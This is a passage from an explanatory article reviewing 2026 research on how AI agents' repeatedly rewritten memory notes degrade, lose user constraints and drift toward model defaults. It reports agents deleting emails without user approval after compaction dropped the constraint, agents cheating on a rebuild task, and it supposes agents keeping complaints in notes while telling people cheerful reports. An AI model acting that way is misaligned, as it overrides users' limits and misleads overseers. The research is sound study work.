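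One experiment used 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, where the solver has to infer a hidden rule from a few examples. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without memory. The researchers then had it distil lessons from the correct solutions, updating its notes after each puzzle and going through the set ten times. With these notes, it solved only ten of the 19. When it consolidated all the solutions in a single pass, it still solved at least 18. The success rate with the repeatedly updated notes was roughly 54%, which the paper's abstract mistakenly gives as the failure rate.

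Over ten repeats of the experiment, the average was 56% with notes updated puzzle by puzzle and 70% with notes from a single pass. Consolidating once therefore did less harm, but still did some.

The fall from 100% probably exaggerates the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles the model had already solved, and it may have solved some of them by luck. They also tested a larger set of 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had each solved in at least half of ten runs without memory. On these, it averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. If the larger set includes the original 19 and the model could reliably solve them, its average without memory should have been at least 79%, rather than 58.5%. A loss of about 20 points over ten rounds is the safer estimate.

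The averages also hide a loss that came much earlier. After one round, the model failed 11 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs. This is unlikely to be chance, since a model that solves a puzzle half the time would fail it ten times in a row only about once in a thousand. The average barely moved because the model had become more reliable on the other 22 puzzles, solving them about 83% of the time.

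Newer models showed a similar pattern when they were free to inspect, revise and delete their notes. The table gives their success on 50 puzzles.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Sonnet 5 finished above its starting level, so its memory was still worth having. Each model's best score is the highest of several measurements, so it would usually exceed the last score even if the scores only fluctuated. With 50 puzzles, such fluctuation could account for much of the decline in GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5, but less easily for the 22-point drops in the other two models.

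The researchers also tested seven published memory systems, and each declined from its peak in at least one setting. The largest drop was 50 points, by Agentic Context Engineering, which maintains an evolving "playbook" of advice, using GPT-5.4-mini on tasks in simulated apps. With Sonnet 5, it dropped 10 points. The length of the notes doesn't explain the declines, because padding the context with up to 790,000 tokens of other puzzles lowered scores by less than four points.

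### What goes wrong in an update

One of the three causes the study identifies is that agents group the wrong episodes together. When the model could choose when to consolidate, it needed 568 examples before its collection covered all six types of puzzle. When it had to consolidate after every batch of eight, it often merged episodes of different types into one lesson.

Agents also drop the conditions under which a lesson applies. In the household simulator, lessons about putting objects away misled agents on similar tasks where they had to clean the object first. Liang and colleagues measured this loss of scope in single notes, and repeated updates made it worse. In a series of 15 simulated science tasks, a memory that carried over from task to task accumulated over-general entries about five times as fast as memories that started afresh for each task.

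The third cause has the opposite effect. When all the puzzles came from one narrow family, the notes became too specific. The model could still solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

The researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or do when it updated its notes after each puzzle, to find out which part of an update caused the damage.

| What the agent could do | Success after 400 steps |
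|---|---|
| Keep no memory | 39% |
| Add, edit and delete notes | 43% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones in view | 50% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70% |
| Keep the raw episodes | 77% |

Preventing edits but allowing deletions raised success by 21 points. Hiding the old notes from an agent that could only add new ones raised it by 20. Much of the harm therefore came from editing old notes and from letting their mistakes influence new notes. Hiding the old notes did not help when the agent updated its memory after every eight puzzles instead of after each one, presumably because mistakes had fewer chances to spread. Deleting notes did no harm, so altering notes is a bigger problem than forgetting them.

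Even the best set of notes did worse than the raw episodes, because an agent loses some information the first time it writes a lesson. In another test, agents that could keep, delete or consolidate their episodes mostly kept them, and agents that couldn't consolidate did just as well. On household tasks, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 91% of the time with raw episodes, 75% with Agentic Context Engineering and 52% with no memory.

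On web tasks, by contrast, Ouyang and colleagues found that extracted lessons worked better than stored transcripts. Their system adds new lessons as it goes, so rewriting old ones could still do harm. The comparison also varies by model and task. In the simulated apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better with Agentic Context Engineering than with raw episodes. An agent also can't keep every transcript in its context indefinitely, so it will eventually need summaries.

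### A wrong conclusion without its working

Summaries tend to keep a conclusion and leave out the evidence behind it. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested the effect of losing that evidence when the conclusion is wrong. In a typical problem, someone buys seven notebooks at $4 each and nine pens at $2 each, for a total of $46. Kwon told the model that the pens came to $27, so it calculated a total of $55. A new session then received a short note about the purchase and a hint that the figure for the pens was wrong.

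When the note listed the items and prices, models almost always worked out the right total. When it gave only the wrong total, none of them could, because they had nothing to recalculate from. Four of the eight models gave a wrong answer 17 to 83 percentage points more often with the wrong total in memory than with an empty note. The other four, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined to answer in both cases.

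These four models' caution depended on being able to decline to answer. When Kwon required a number in the answer field, as many business systems do, they gave the wrong total they remembered in 72% to 100% of cases. When the note was empty, they had to guess and never gave that total.

The mistake also carries into later notes. In a chain of eight purchases, each session received a 200-character note from the previous one and updated the running total. One error planted at the start made about seven of the eight totals wrong. Without it, every total was right, so the rewriting itself introduced no errors in this case. Listing the items instead of the total prevented the problem only until the list outgrew the note.

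Something similar seems to happen in longer tasks. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out an entry in its summary. After compaction, an agent can't tell which entries record something it observed and which the summariser inferred. The study covered only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents follow their summaries without trouble.

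### Why no summary can keep everything that matters

Rate–distortion theory is the branch of information theory that deals with the trade-off between the size of a record and the errors it causes. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, apply it to memory. Suppose a summary can hold *B* bits and a later session has to answer a question *Q*. If *B* is less than the amount of information the answer requires, the chance of an error is at least

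$$\frac{H(Y \mid Q) - B - 1}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|}$$

where *H*(*Y*|*Q*) is the uncertainty about the answer *Y*, in bits, for someone who knows only the question, and |𝒴| is the number of possible answers. With 1,024 equally likely answers, the uncertainty is 10 bits. A summary that devotes 4 bits to the matter will lead to an error at least (10 − 4 − 1)/10 = 50% of the time, however capable the model that reads it.

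A page of notes holds thousands of bits, enough to answer almost any single question. But the agent has to write the page before it knows what it will need in the next session, so it must divide the space among the questions that might come up. If it guesses wrong and has discarded the original, it can't recover what it left out. It then writes the next summary from what remains.

Colaco and Lahjouji predict that errors will grow faster than linearly with the number of summaries, while an agent that can look things up in an archive will stay accurate. They tested this by having a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read a long document containing twelve facts. With an archive, it recalled about 95% of them however often it compacted its memory. With repeated summaries, it recalled between 33% and 56%, and did worst when it summarised most often.

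The result shows a large advantage for the archive, but it doesn't clearly show that the loss accelerates, since the model had lost roughly half the facts at every frequency tested. The formula doesn't establish the predicted acceleration either, because it limits what one summary can do and doesn't describe how losses build up over several.

### Eight agents and one agent with eight lives

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Yibo Liu (2026) built 56 small games with hidden rules to separate the effect of rewriting a note many times from the effect of keeping it short. In one game, the player sees dials, buttons and lamps and must work out that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. The rules of every game fit into 300 characters, and models given these rules nearly always did well.

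A single agent played each game eight times and remembered everything. In a second arrangement, a chain of eight agents played once each, and each agent left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. By the eighth game, the chain had reached the level the single agent had reached after 2.5 to 4.1 games, depending on the model.

Liu then changed one thing at a time. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores out of 5 over the last four rounds, for the ten games where its chain lost the most.

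| What each new agent received | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A note based on the full record of all earlier games | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Nothing, because the same agent kept playing | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent made no real difference. Compressing the record once lowered the score by 0.82 points, and basing each note on the previous one lowered it by another 1.82, or 70% of the total loss. The loss was larger than usual in these ten games because Liu chose them for their large losses. Across all 56 games, the chain scored 3.77 and the single agent 4.41, and basing the notes on the full record recovered 0.39 points of that 0.64-point gap.

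Agents forgot some rules, but they also rarely added missing ones to their notes. If a note stated a rule correctly, the next note did too 89% of the time, but a missing rule appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. Some rules take several games to work out. An agent that has played only once may see a clue without recognising it and leave it out of its note, so the next agent can't combine that clue with its own. Asking agents for evidence or a structured list of open questions barely helped, but giving them access to the full record did help.

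The same could happen with an agent's mistakes. If the furniture-shop agent treats elderly customers badly once a week, each case may look too minor to record, and the agent would then never notice the pattern in any session.

### Limits disappear sooner than goals

Loss through rewriting would be directional if some kinds of content were consistently lost before others. The kind that matters most for values is an instruction that restricts how an agent does a task without changing its goal, such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm". *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a side constraint.

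Researchers asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had lost the constraint. In one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails. Changes like this may be why unauthorised deletions still occurred in 13 sessions when the constraint was repeated after compaction.

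Wang and colleagues then built a larger test, ConPACT. They inserted constraints into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, and on average only 17% survived a single compaction. Constraints on how the agent should reach an answer or action survived least often.

Some of these losses were reasonable. One set of test conversations joined about 128 separate chats, so a summariser could reasonably treat an instruction in the first as no longer applying to the last. Most of the summarisers were also small open models. But no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests, and those constraints did apply to the task.

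*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports much better retention in 44 real sessions with Claude Code. The summaries kept 81% of 269 user instructions. They dropped only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

The loss also grew with repeated compaction. In a separate test, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the instructions for writing summaries explicitly called for constraints. Some of this growth may be due to differences in which models' runs lasted long enough to produce later summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51, so the later averages would be higher if they included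 a larger share of runs by models like Codex.

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, which it can do without the rules. The agent can also recover its goal and progress from its own files, but a user's warning may exist only in the conversation. Kwon found a related pattern when a small model summarised sessions in which the answer depended on one dull rule, such as a rate or an exemption. As the space for the summary shrank, the model kept vivid but useless details and dropped the rule.

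Some evidence suggests that no one kind of information always disappears first. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) states that exact values, edge cases and exceptions go first, but its experiments assume this rather than show it. Liu found that notes recorded dangers no worse than goals or quantities. In those games, though, an agent that ignored a danger lost, so it needed to know about dangers to succeed. An agent can usually complete its task without remembering a user's request to leave a file alone.

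### From lost limits to changed values

An agent that keeps its goals but loses its limits will pursue those goals by a wider range of means. If each rewrite lost instructions at the rates Salle and colleagues found in real sessions, 83% of the instructions about what to build would remain after three rewrites, but only 25% of those about what to leave alone. Each further rewrite would increase the imbalance, so more experience would not correct it.

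This calculation is probably too pessimistic. In the test with three rules, a constant rate of loss would have removed 2.9 of them by the tenth summary, but only 1.9 were missing. Users also repeat their instructions, especially after an agent breaks one.

Losing only part of a limit can make an agent too cautious, as when "do not delete emails until I confirm" becomes "do not delete emails". Whether rewriting pushes agents towards wider action therefore depends on whether it mostly removes whole limits or only the exceptions to them. The studies of compaction checked whether each constraint survived, but did not report how often a surviving one had become stricter.

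The decline in task success measured in *Useful Memories Become Faulty* doesn't show whether rewriting a memory loses the limits a user has set, because the paper's puzzles contained no such limits. Task scores can also hold steady while limits disappear. In experiments by Salle and colleagues, compacting more often made little difference to task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, even though the summaries were losing rules. The lost rules can't have started the cheating the researchers saw, because it began before the first compaction.

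The inbox experiment comes closest to testing effective values, because the agent did something the user had forbidden. But it involved one model, one task and one compaction. A fuller test would give two groups of agents a goal and several limits, then offer them an easy way to reach the goal by breaking a limit. Before that offer, the first group would consolidate its notes ten times during unrelated work, while the second would rewrite its notes from the log each time. If the first group broke the limits more often than the second, repeated consolidation would be the cause.

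The effect should also vary with the kind of limit. An agent that forgets it must ask before deleting emails may ask anyway, because its training has made it careful with irreversible actions. But it couldn't have learned from training that Mr Osei doesn't want calls at work. Rewriting is therefore most likely to erase a limit from the agent's behaviour when that limit is particular to one user.

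## Why repeated rewriting drifts towards the model's own expectations

An agent that rewrites a vague note has to decide what the note means, and it has only the text and its own expectations to go on. Suppose the furniture-shop agent reads that a customer "was difficult about the delivery". She may have been hostile, or her delivery may have been complicated. A model that expects most customers to be friendly will tend to choose the second reading, and its next version of the note will make her sound friendlier. Over many rewrites, such choices can replace the record of what the agent experienced with what the model expected.

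### Iterated learning

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, modelled what happens to a language when each generation learns it from the speech of the one before. Each learner starts with a prior, a probability for each possible language before hearing anything. The learner hears some utterances, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, picks a language at random in proportion to the updated probabilities, and speaks it to the next learner. Over the generations, the chance that a learner ends up with a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner heard.

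The same mathematics applies to notes if the text of a note takes the place of the utterances and the rewriter's reading of it takes the place of the language. Let *h* be a reading and *d* a text. If the readings at one stage follow the prior *P*(*h*), the readings at the next stage have the probabilities

$$\sum_d P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = \sum_d P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = P(h)$$

The first step is Bayes' rule. The second holds because the probabilities of all the texts that a given reading could produce sum to one. Readings that follow the prior before a rewrite therefore still follow it afterwards. Any chain that can move between all the readings will approach the prior, which affects every rewrite, whereas the original experience enters only once.

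Suppose a model thinks that 20% of users are hostile, and that a text conveys its writer's reading correctly 70% of the time. The first writer knows that this user is hostile. If the text suggests hostility, the next rewriter will put the chance of hostility at

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.37$$

If the text wrongly suggests friendliness, the same calculation gives 0.10. The chance that the first rewriter concludes the user is hostile is therefore 0.7 × 0.37 + 0.3 × 0.10, or about 0.29. The table shows how this chance changes from one rewriter to the next, and how it would change if texts were right 95% of the time.

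| Rewrites | Texts right 70% of the time | Texts right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 79% |
| 2 | 21% | 63% |
| 5 | 20% | 37% |
| 10 | 20% | 24% |

Clearer writing slows the forgetting but doesn't change the end result. These percentages describe what each rewriter concludes. The share of notes that suggest hostility settles at 38% instead, because some rewriters who think the user is friendly write notes that sound hostile. Counting hostile-sounding notes would therefore give the wrong estimate of what the model expects.

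The result changes if each rewriter picks the likelier reading instead of sampling. If texts are right 70% of the time, the user behind a hostile-sounding text has only a 37% chance of being hostile, so every rewriter concludes that the user is friendly and the hostile reading disappears at the first rewrite. If texts are right 90% of the time, each rewriter believes whatever the text suggests. Errors are then equally common in both directions, and the chance of a hostile reading settles at 50%, well above the prior. Griffiths and Kalish likewise found that for learners of this kind, the outcome depends on how much information passes between them as well as on the prior.

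This drift biases the notes in one direction only if the overall mix of users differs from what the model expects. If 20% of users really are hostile, the notes will be right on average, but they will no longer show which users are hostile. If half are hostile, the notes will understate hostility no matter how many users the agent meets.

### Fresh evidence and a kept original

The chain loses information about the user because no new information enters it. Suppose instead that each rewriter also sees one new encounter with the user, which looks hostile 70% of the time if the user is hostile and friendly 70% of the time if the user is friendly. If the rewriters combine this with the previous note by Bayes' rule, the chance of a hostile reading settles at 28% for a hostile user and 17% for a friendly one. The notes now depend on what the user is like, but only weakly, because each rewrite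 blurs the evidence from all the earlier encounters.

Keeping the original works much better. An agent with ten encounters in its log, seven of which looked hostile, could weigh them all at once and would put the chance of hostility at 88%. Even if the log held only the first text, going back to it each time would keep the chance of a hostile reading at 29%, however many times the agent rewrote its note.

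Liu's chains of agents played games with hidden rules and got new evidence at each step. On average, they kept improving up to the eighth game, but the share of rules that GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated correctly rose from 30% after the first game to 50% by the fifth and then stopped rising. When a note stated a rule wrongly, the next note repeated the error 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time. In the ten games with the largest losses, raising the limit on note length from 300 to 1,500 characters increased the chain's score from 1.65 to 3.83 out of 5, probably because the longer notes had room for observations as well as conclusions. The things in these games had made-up names, so the model had few expectations about them. Notes about customers or colleagues could drift more.

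### Do language models behave like these learners?

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran such chains on GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. In one, they told the model a man's current age and asked how long he would live. A program then picked a random age between 1 and the model's answer, and they asked again using that age. Chains about lifespans, film takings, baking times and other quantities settled within one to eleven steps on distributions similar to those from experiments with people. The model's weights never changed, so passing text along was enough to produce the effect.

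When Zhu and Griffiths asked about a coin, the chains drifted towards coins that always or never landed heads. People's answers do the same, but it would be strange for a model to expect most coins to be like that. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found another explanation. Suppose a model copies the proportion it sees, so that after 7 heads in 10 tosses it predicts 70 in the next 100. The program then tosses a simulated coin with that bias ten times and reports the new result. Eventually, chance will produce ten heads or none, and the model's prediction will never change again. A chain that starts from 7 heads will end at all heads 70% of the time, even if the model has no expectations about coins.

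Cui and Yu tested whether chains follow the model's prior by starting them from different points. Chains that follow the prior should end in the same place wherever they start. GPT-4o mini's coin chains ended in different places, which fitted the copying explanation, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's always settled around half heads. GPT-4o tended to avoid predicting zero heads, and this small bias was enough to make nearly every chain end at all heads. On lifespans, each of the six models' chains ended in the same place wherever they started.

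A chain of notes may end in an extreme position that the model did not expect, because small random copying errors alone could turn a slight imbalance in the agent's early experience into a firm rule. Chains also don't always settle. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, found that repeated rephrasing sometimes led to a small set of recurring sentences and sometimes kept producing new ones for as long as they ran it.

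However, the theory doesn't require strict Bayesian reasoning. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites work in which a different kind of learner showed similar dynamics, because those learners also learned imperfectly from one another's imperfect output.

### Passing stories from model to model

Psychologists have long studied memory by having people retell a story in a chain, as in the game of telephone. *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) repeated five of these studies with the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. The model summarised a story, then summarised its own summary, then summarised the result. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

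The model favoured the same kinds of content as people do. In a story about a flight to Australia, it kept more of the unpleasant events, such as sitting next to a man with a cold, than of the pleasant ones, such as an upgrade to business class. When the traveller saw a man "taking" an old woman's bag, the summaries usually described him as a thief. The model also kept more of the content that fitted gender stereotypes, concerned relationships between people or warned of a threat. The share it kept was about 6 percentage points higher for stereotyped content, 12 for negative content, 32 for social content and 52 for threats. Most of the change came in the first summary, so these preferences would affect even an agent that wrote a single note. But most of the experiments used only one story each, with five chains of summaries per story.

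Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran longer chains on six models that were also small or early by current standards. Each chain passed a text through 50 steps, with an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. The researchers measured the text's toxicity, how positive it was, how hard it was to read and its length. They then fitted a straight line to predict each property at the end of the chain from its value at the start:

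$$\text{final} = I + s \times \text{initial}$$

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed value, *I*/(1−*s*), called the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1−*s*. For example, with *I* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.2, texts that start at 0 and 1 reach 0.4 and 0.6 after 50 steps, and 0.48 and 0.52 after another 50. They are approaching an attractor at 0.5, which has a strength of 0.8.

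Toxicity had the strongest attractors and fell quickly to almost zero. Instruction training seemed to strengthen the attraction, which suggests that developers partly determine where such chains end up. Looser instructions also strengthened the attraction. Changes were most predictable when the model continued a text and least predictable when it rephrased one. If this applies to notes, an agent told to draw insights from its notes would drift towards its defaults faster than one told only to shorten them.

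Results from the first step predicted later results poorly. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's at first, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic. The attractor measure can also be misleading. The two Llama models' texts separated into a positive and a negative group, and a single straight line can place the attractor between them, where few texts end up.

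The most detailed results for a more recent model come from *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026). They passed texts through 100 steps of Gemini 3.0 Flash, each time asking it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. On average, about nine of the 26 facts and qualifications in a news article about library renovations survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, while hedged statements typically disappeared after a single step.

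Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners that differed in how certain they sounded. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale, and all of them moved to around 4.4, so the tentative ones became firmer and the emphatic ones more moderate. The texts that began as assertive still finished slightly higher, at 4.54 on average, than the hedged ones, at 4.29. In the earlier example about sofas, a tentative remark became a rule. These results suggest that repeated rewriting could also soften a rule that was too firm to begin with, although nobody has tested this on an agent's notes.

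Some emotions survived rewriting better than others. In posts about leaving a job, anger was still the main emotion in 94% of the chains that started with it, and anxiety in 96%, but disgust remained in only 4% and usually turned into hope. When Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to pass the final text to a human reader instead of another agent, the share of anxious texts that still read as anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and the share of angry texts that still read as angry fell from 94% to 59%.

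The text that repeated rewriting ends with depends on the instruction as well as the model. This suggests that an agent's complaints about its work could persist in its notes for other agents while its reports to people sounded cheerful. A developer who read only the reports would miss the complaints.

### When agents rewrite who they are

In these chains the starting text is the only experience, so any consistent drift away from it must come from the rewriting. A working agent also has new experiences, which make the cause of a change much harder to identify. Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *MICROVERSE* when they let agents edit descriptions of their own identities.

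Claude Haiku 4.5 played 25 characters in a simulated desert where they had to find water to survive. The characters ranged from deeply helpful to ruthless, and each had a profile listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. When a character had built up enough important memories, the model received the character's original profile, its current profile and some of those memories, and could revise the current profile.

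Over nine runs, the characters added 111 moral boundaries. The largest category, with 27, concerned self-deception and included "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Some ruthless characters also added boundaries that protected others. In a second experiment, the ruthless group gained two such boundaries in each of two runs and none in a third, while the deeply helpful group showed no net change.

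A ruthless character may become kinder because it has learned from life in the desert, or because the model is returning to the helpful character its developers trained into it. Showing the model an old and a new profile side by side may also prompt it to write a story of moral growth. Ng and colleagues say that their experiments can't separate these explanations.

The evidence for any change is also weak. In one run, the ruthless group gained nine boundaries overall, but only one when the researchers excluded rewordings and boundaries that did not protect others. In the second experiment, only 8 of 75 profiles changed. Many characters died before they could revise theirs, and the researchers did not test whether a new boundary changed a character's behaviour.

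Ng and colleagues call for comparisons with agents that have no assigned character and with a world where water is plentiful. Varying the character and the world together would help. If ruthless and helpful characters ended up with similar profiles across both worlds, the model would probably be returning to a default. If their profiles became similar within each world but differed between the worlds, experience would be the better explanation. Starting from different profiles in the desert alone, as in Cui and Yu's test, would not be enough to distinguish these explanations, because characters facing the same hardships might learn the same lessons.

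### When a return to the default is harmful

Drift towards a model's expectations isn't necessarily harmful. Liang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 acted far less safely with its own notes about permission than with no memory. If further rewriting had brought those notes closer to what the model would do without them, it would have acted more safely. Such drift could also gradually remove a grudge against a manager or a habit of flattering one particular user.

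The drift could also erase lessons the agent was right to learn. If a customer has twice claimed refunds for furniture that arrived undamaged, a note that drifts towards describing a typical customer will leave the shop open to a third false claim. The drift first removes what the model would not have predicted about a person, which is often the information most worth recording.

To judge whether a change is harmful, researchers would therefore have to compare the latest note with the experience log and with what the model does without memory. A note that has moved away from the log and towards the model's no-memory behaviour has lost something the agent learned. Whether this loss matters depends on whether the lesson was justified, which researchers can check only in the log.

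A note may do harm even when it has drifted all the way to the model's default assumption. Without a note, a model that assumes a customer is honest might still check. If its memory describes the customer as honest, the model may mistake its own assumption for an observation and skip the check. This might help explain why some agents did worse after repeated consolidation than with no memory, although those tests measured only puzzle-solving.

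### How agents' notes differ from these chains

An agent can leave an entry in a memory file untouched for months while it updates others, and an entry that it copies exactly does not drift. Griffiths and Kalish's result holds only if every reading has some chance of turning into every other. An entry that never changes doesn't meet this condition, so it can preserve an unusual fact or a mistake indefinitely.

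The theory also assumes that all the learners share one prior. When a developer replaces an agent's model, the notes stay, but the model rewriting them now has different expectations. Notes that had settled under the old model could start changing again, even if nothing new had happened to the agent.

The largest difference is that an agent's notes affect what it experiences next, whereas the text in the telephone experiments had no effect on the world. An agent that has recorded that a customer is hostile may write to her curtly, receive a sharp reply and record that too. Each new encounter then seems to confirm the note, and the belief can stay far from both the model's expectations and the truth. Something like this may have sustained Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief in a hostile adversary in the AI Village. Fresh evidence stops a chain from forgetting, but it corrects an agent only if the agent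 can interpret it without relying on the note being tested.

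## Checks on what enters memory

Since new experience may not correct a mistaken note, developers need other checks. Better instructions for writing notes prevent some mistakes, and a program that lists an agent's failed actions can keep the agent's diagnosis closer to the log. Researchers have also proposed testing each note before the agent stores it, storing no advice, and checking notes against an unedited log to correct them.

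### Trying to break a lesson before storing it

A lesson that helps in the episode it came from may do harm in others. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats each lesson as a hypothesis and looks for cases where it fails. The agent has to state when the lesson applies, what to do differently, what should result, and which automatic check can confirm it. For example, one lesson applies when a user asks for a return flight and gives both dates. The agent should fill in both dates before searching, and the booking database should end up with both flights.

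The system then tries out the lesson without storing it. It compares the agent's results with and without the lesson on three groups of tasks:

- 8 tasks where the lesson should help
- 16 tasks chosen to expose a rule that is too broad, such as tasks that look similar but call for different behaviour
- 16 tasks that the agent could already do

By default, the system stores the lesson if it raises the average score on the first group by at least 3 percentage points, fails on no more than 5% of the second group, and lowers the score on the third by no more than 1 point. One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so a single failure in the second group blocks a lesson. If a useful lesson fails in a recognisable kind of case, the system narrows the lesson's conditions once and tests it again.

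In one case, an agent had learned to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned rescheduling. This rule raised its score on the first group of tasks by 10.4 points, but the agent failed three of the 16 tasks in the second group because it also applied the rule when a user wanted an additional event or a different reminder. A narrower version applied only when there was exactly one matching event and the user explicitly asked to change its time. With that version, the agent failed none of the 16 tasks, and its score on the first group still rose by 7.6 points.

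In one run, 104 of 380 lessons passed. Another 101 improved performance on the first group of tasks enough but failed the other tests, so a system that tested only for improvement would have stored them too. With all the tests in place, an agent built on DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded on 39.8% of WebArena's web tasks, compared with 26.4% for Agentic Context Engineering on the same model. When Tang and colleagues removed the second group of tasks, the share of stored lessons that damaged performance on new tasks rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. Success on WebArena fell only to 37.4%, so harmful lessons can become much more common without greatly lowering an agent's success rate.

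The procedure takes a lot of computation because each lesson needs up to 80 task runs, 40 with it and 40 without, and the agent can propose three lessons per episode. It also needs a program that can check the results. When a language model judged them instead, 9.4% of the stored lessons were harmful. The 16-task test is also small, so a lesson that fails in 10% of such cases would still pass all 16 about 19% of the time.

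### Replaying the decision behind a note

Another test needs less computation because it checks a note only against the decision it came from. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Anchor that does this. The model reviews a finished task, selects up to five decisions that mattered, labels each one good or bad, and writes a hint about it. Anchor then restores the exact context of each decision and measures how likely the model is to choose each action with and without the hint. It does not carry out any of the actions.

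If *P* and *P*′ are the two sets of probabilities and *P̄* is their average, the size of the change is

$$M=\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\bar P)+\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P'\,\|\,\bar P)$$

where *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. *M* runs from 0 to 1 bit. With two possible actions, a hint that raises the chance of one from 60% to 90% gives about 0.09 bits.

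A hint about a good decision must change the probabilities by at least 0.05 bits, raise the probability of the good action by at least 4 percentage points, and leave that action as the most likely choice. A hint about a bad decision must change the probabilities by at least 0.12 bits and either lower the probability of the bad action by at least 10 percentage points or make a different action the most likely.

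The direction of a hint's effect matters as well as its size, because a hint can make the wrong action more likely. Suppose the model is equally likely to choose either of two actions, and only one of them works. A hint that raises the chance of the right action to 75% has the same *M* as one that lowers it to 25%. Yin and colleagues tested 2,785 hints from household tasks and found that most barely changed the model's preferences. Some of the others made a good action less likely or a bad one more likely.

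On 402 new household tasks, checking the direction of a hint's effect helped much more than checking only its size. Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 61.2% of the time with no memory, 73.4% when it stored every hint and 74.9% when it stored every hint with a large enough effect. When it also checked the direction, it succeeded 96.3% of the time and stored 41% fewer hints than when it kept them all. On shopping tasks, Anchor used about a third fewer tokens than ReasoningBank, even counting the replays.

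Anchor's weakness is that it relies on the model's own labels of which decisions were good, so it can favour a lesson drawn from chance over a sound one. If the furniture-shop agent books its more reliable courier and the van breaks down, the model may label the booking a mistake. A note recommending the other courier can then pass because it makes the original choice less likely, while a note correctly advising the agent to book the same courier again will probably fail.

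Anchor also needs a list of possible actions and access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. On the household tasks, it compared only the first token of each action, usually the verb, so it couldn't distinguish taking an apple from taking a mug.

### Keeping the records and discarding the advice

Anti-Persistence, the system in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026), stores a record of each task and its result instead of lessons. When a new task arrives, it retrieves up to five records of similar tasks. It either gives these to the agent unchanged or uses them to write one of three kinds of advice: useful patterns of action from successes, a plan based on successes, or warnings based on failures. It chooses among the four options according to what worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for the extra model call needed to write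 advice. After the task, it deletes the advice and keeps the new record.

Across three sets of tasks and three models, agents succeeded 59.9% of the time with Anti-Persistence, 53.5% with stored records alone and 49.0% with stored lessons alone. Anti-Persistence also needed the fewest model calls on average. But Wang and colleagues counted calls, not tokens, and a call that includes several full records can be long.

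They also compared deleting the advice with storing it for later tasks. Llama-4-Scout succeeded on 54.7% of household tasks when the system deleted the advice and 26.7% when the system stored it, slightly below its 29.3% with no memory. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger agent on these tasks, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%.

Errors can still return through the records. If bad advice leads an agent to take a wrong action, the action stays in the record after the advice is gone, and the agent may later draw the same bad lesson from it. Retrieval can also make the evidence selective again, because two of the four methods read only successes. The method that writes warnings reads up to five failures and at most one success, so a reliable tool that has occasionally failed could look unreliable.

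### Correcting notes against a log

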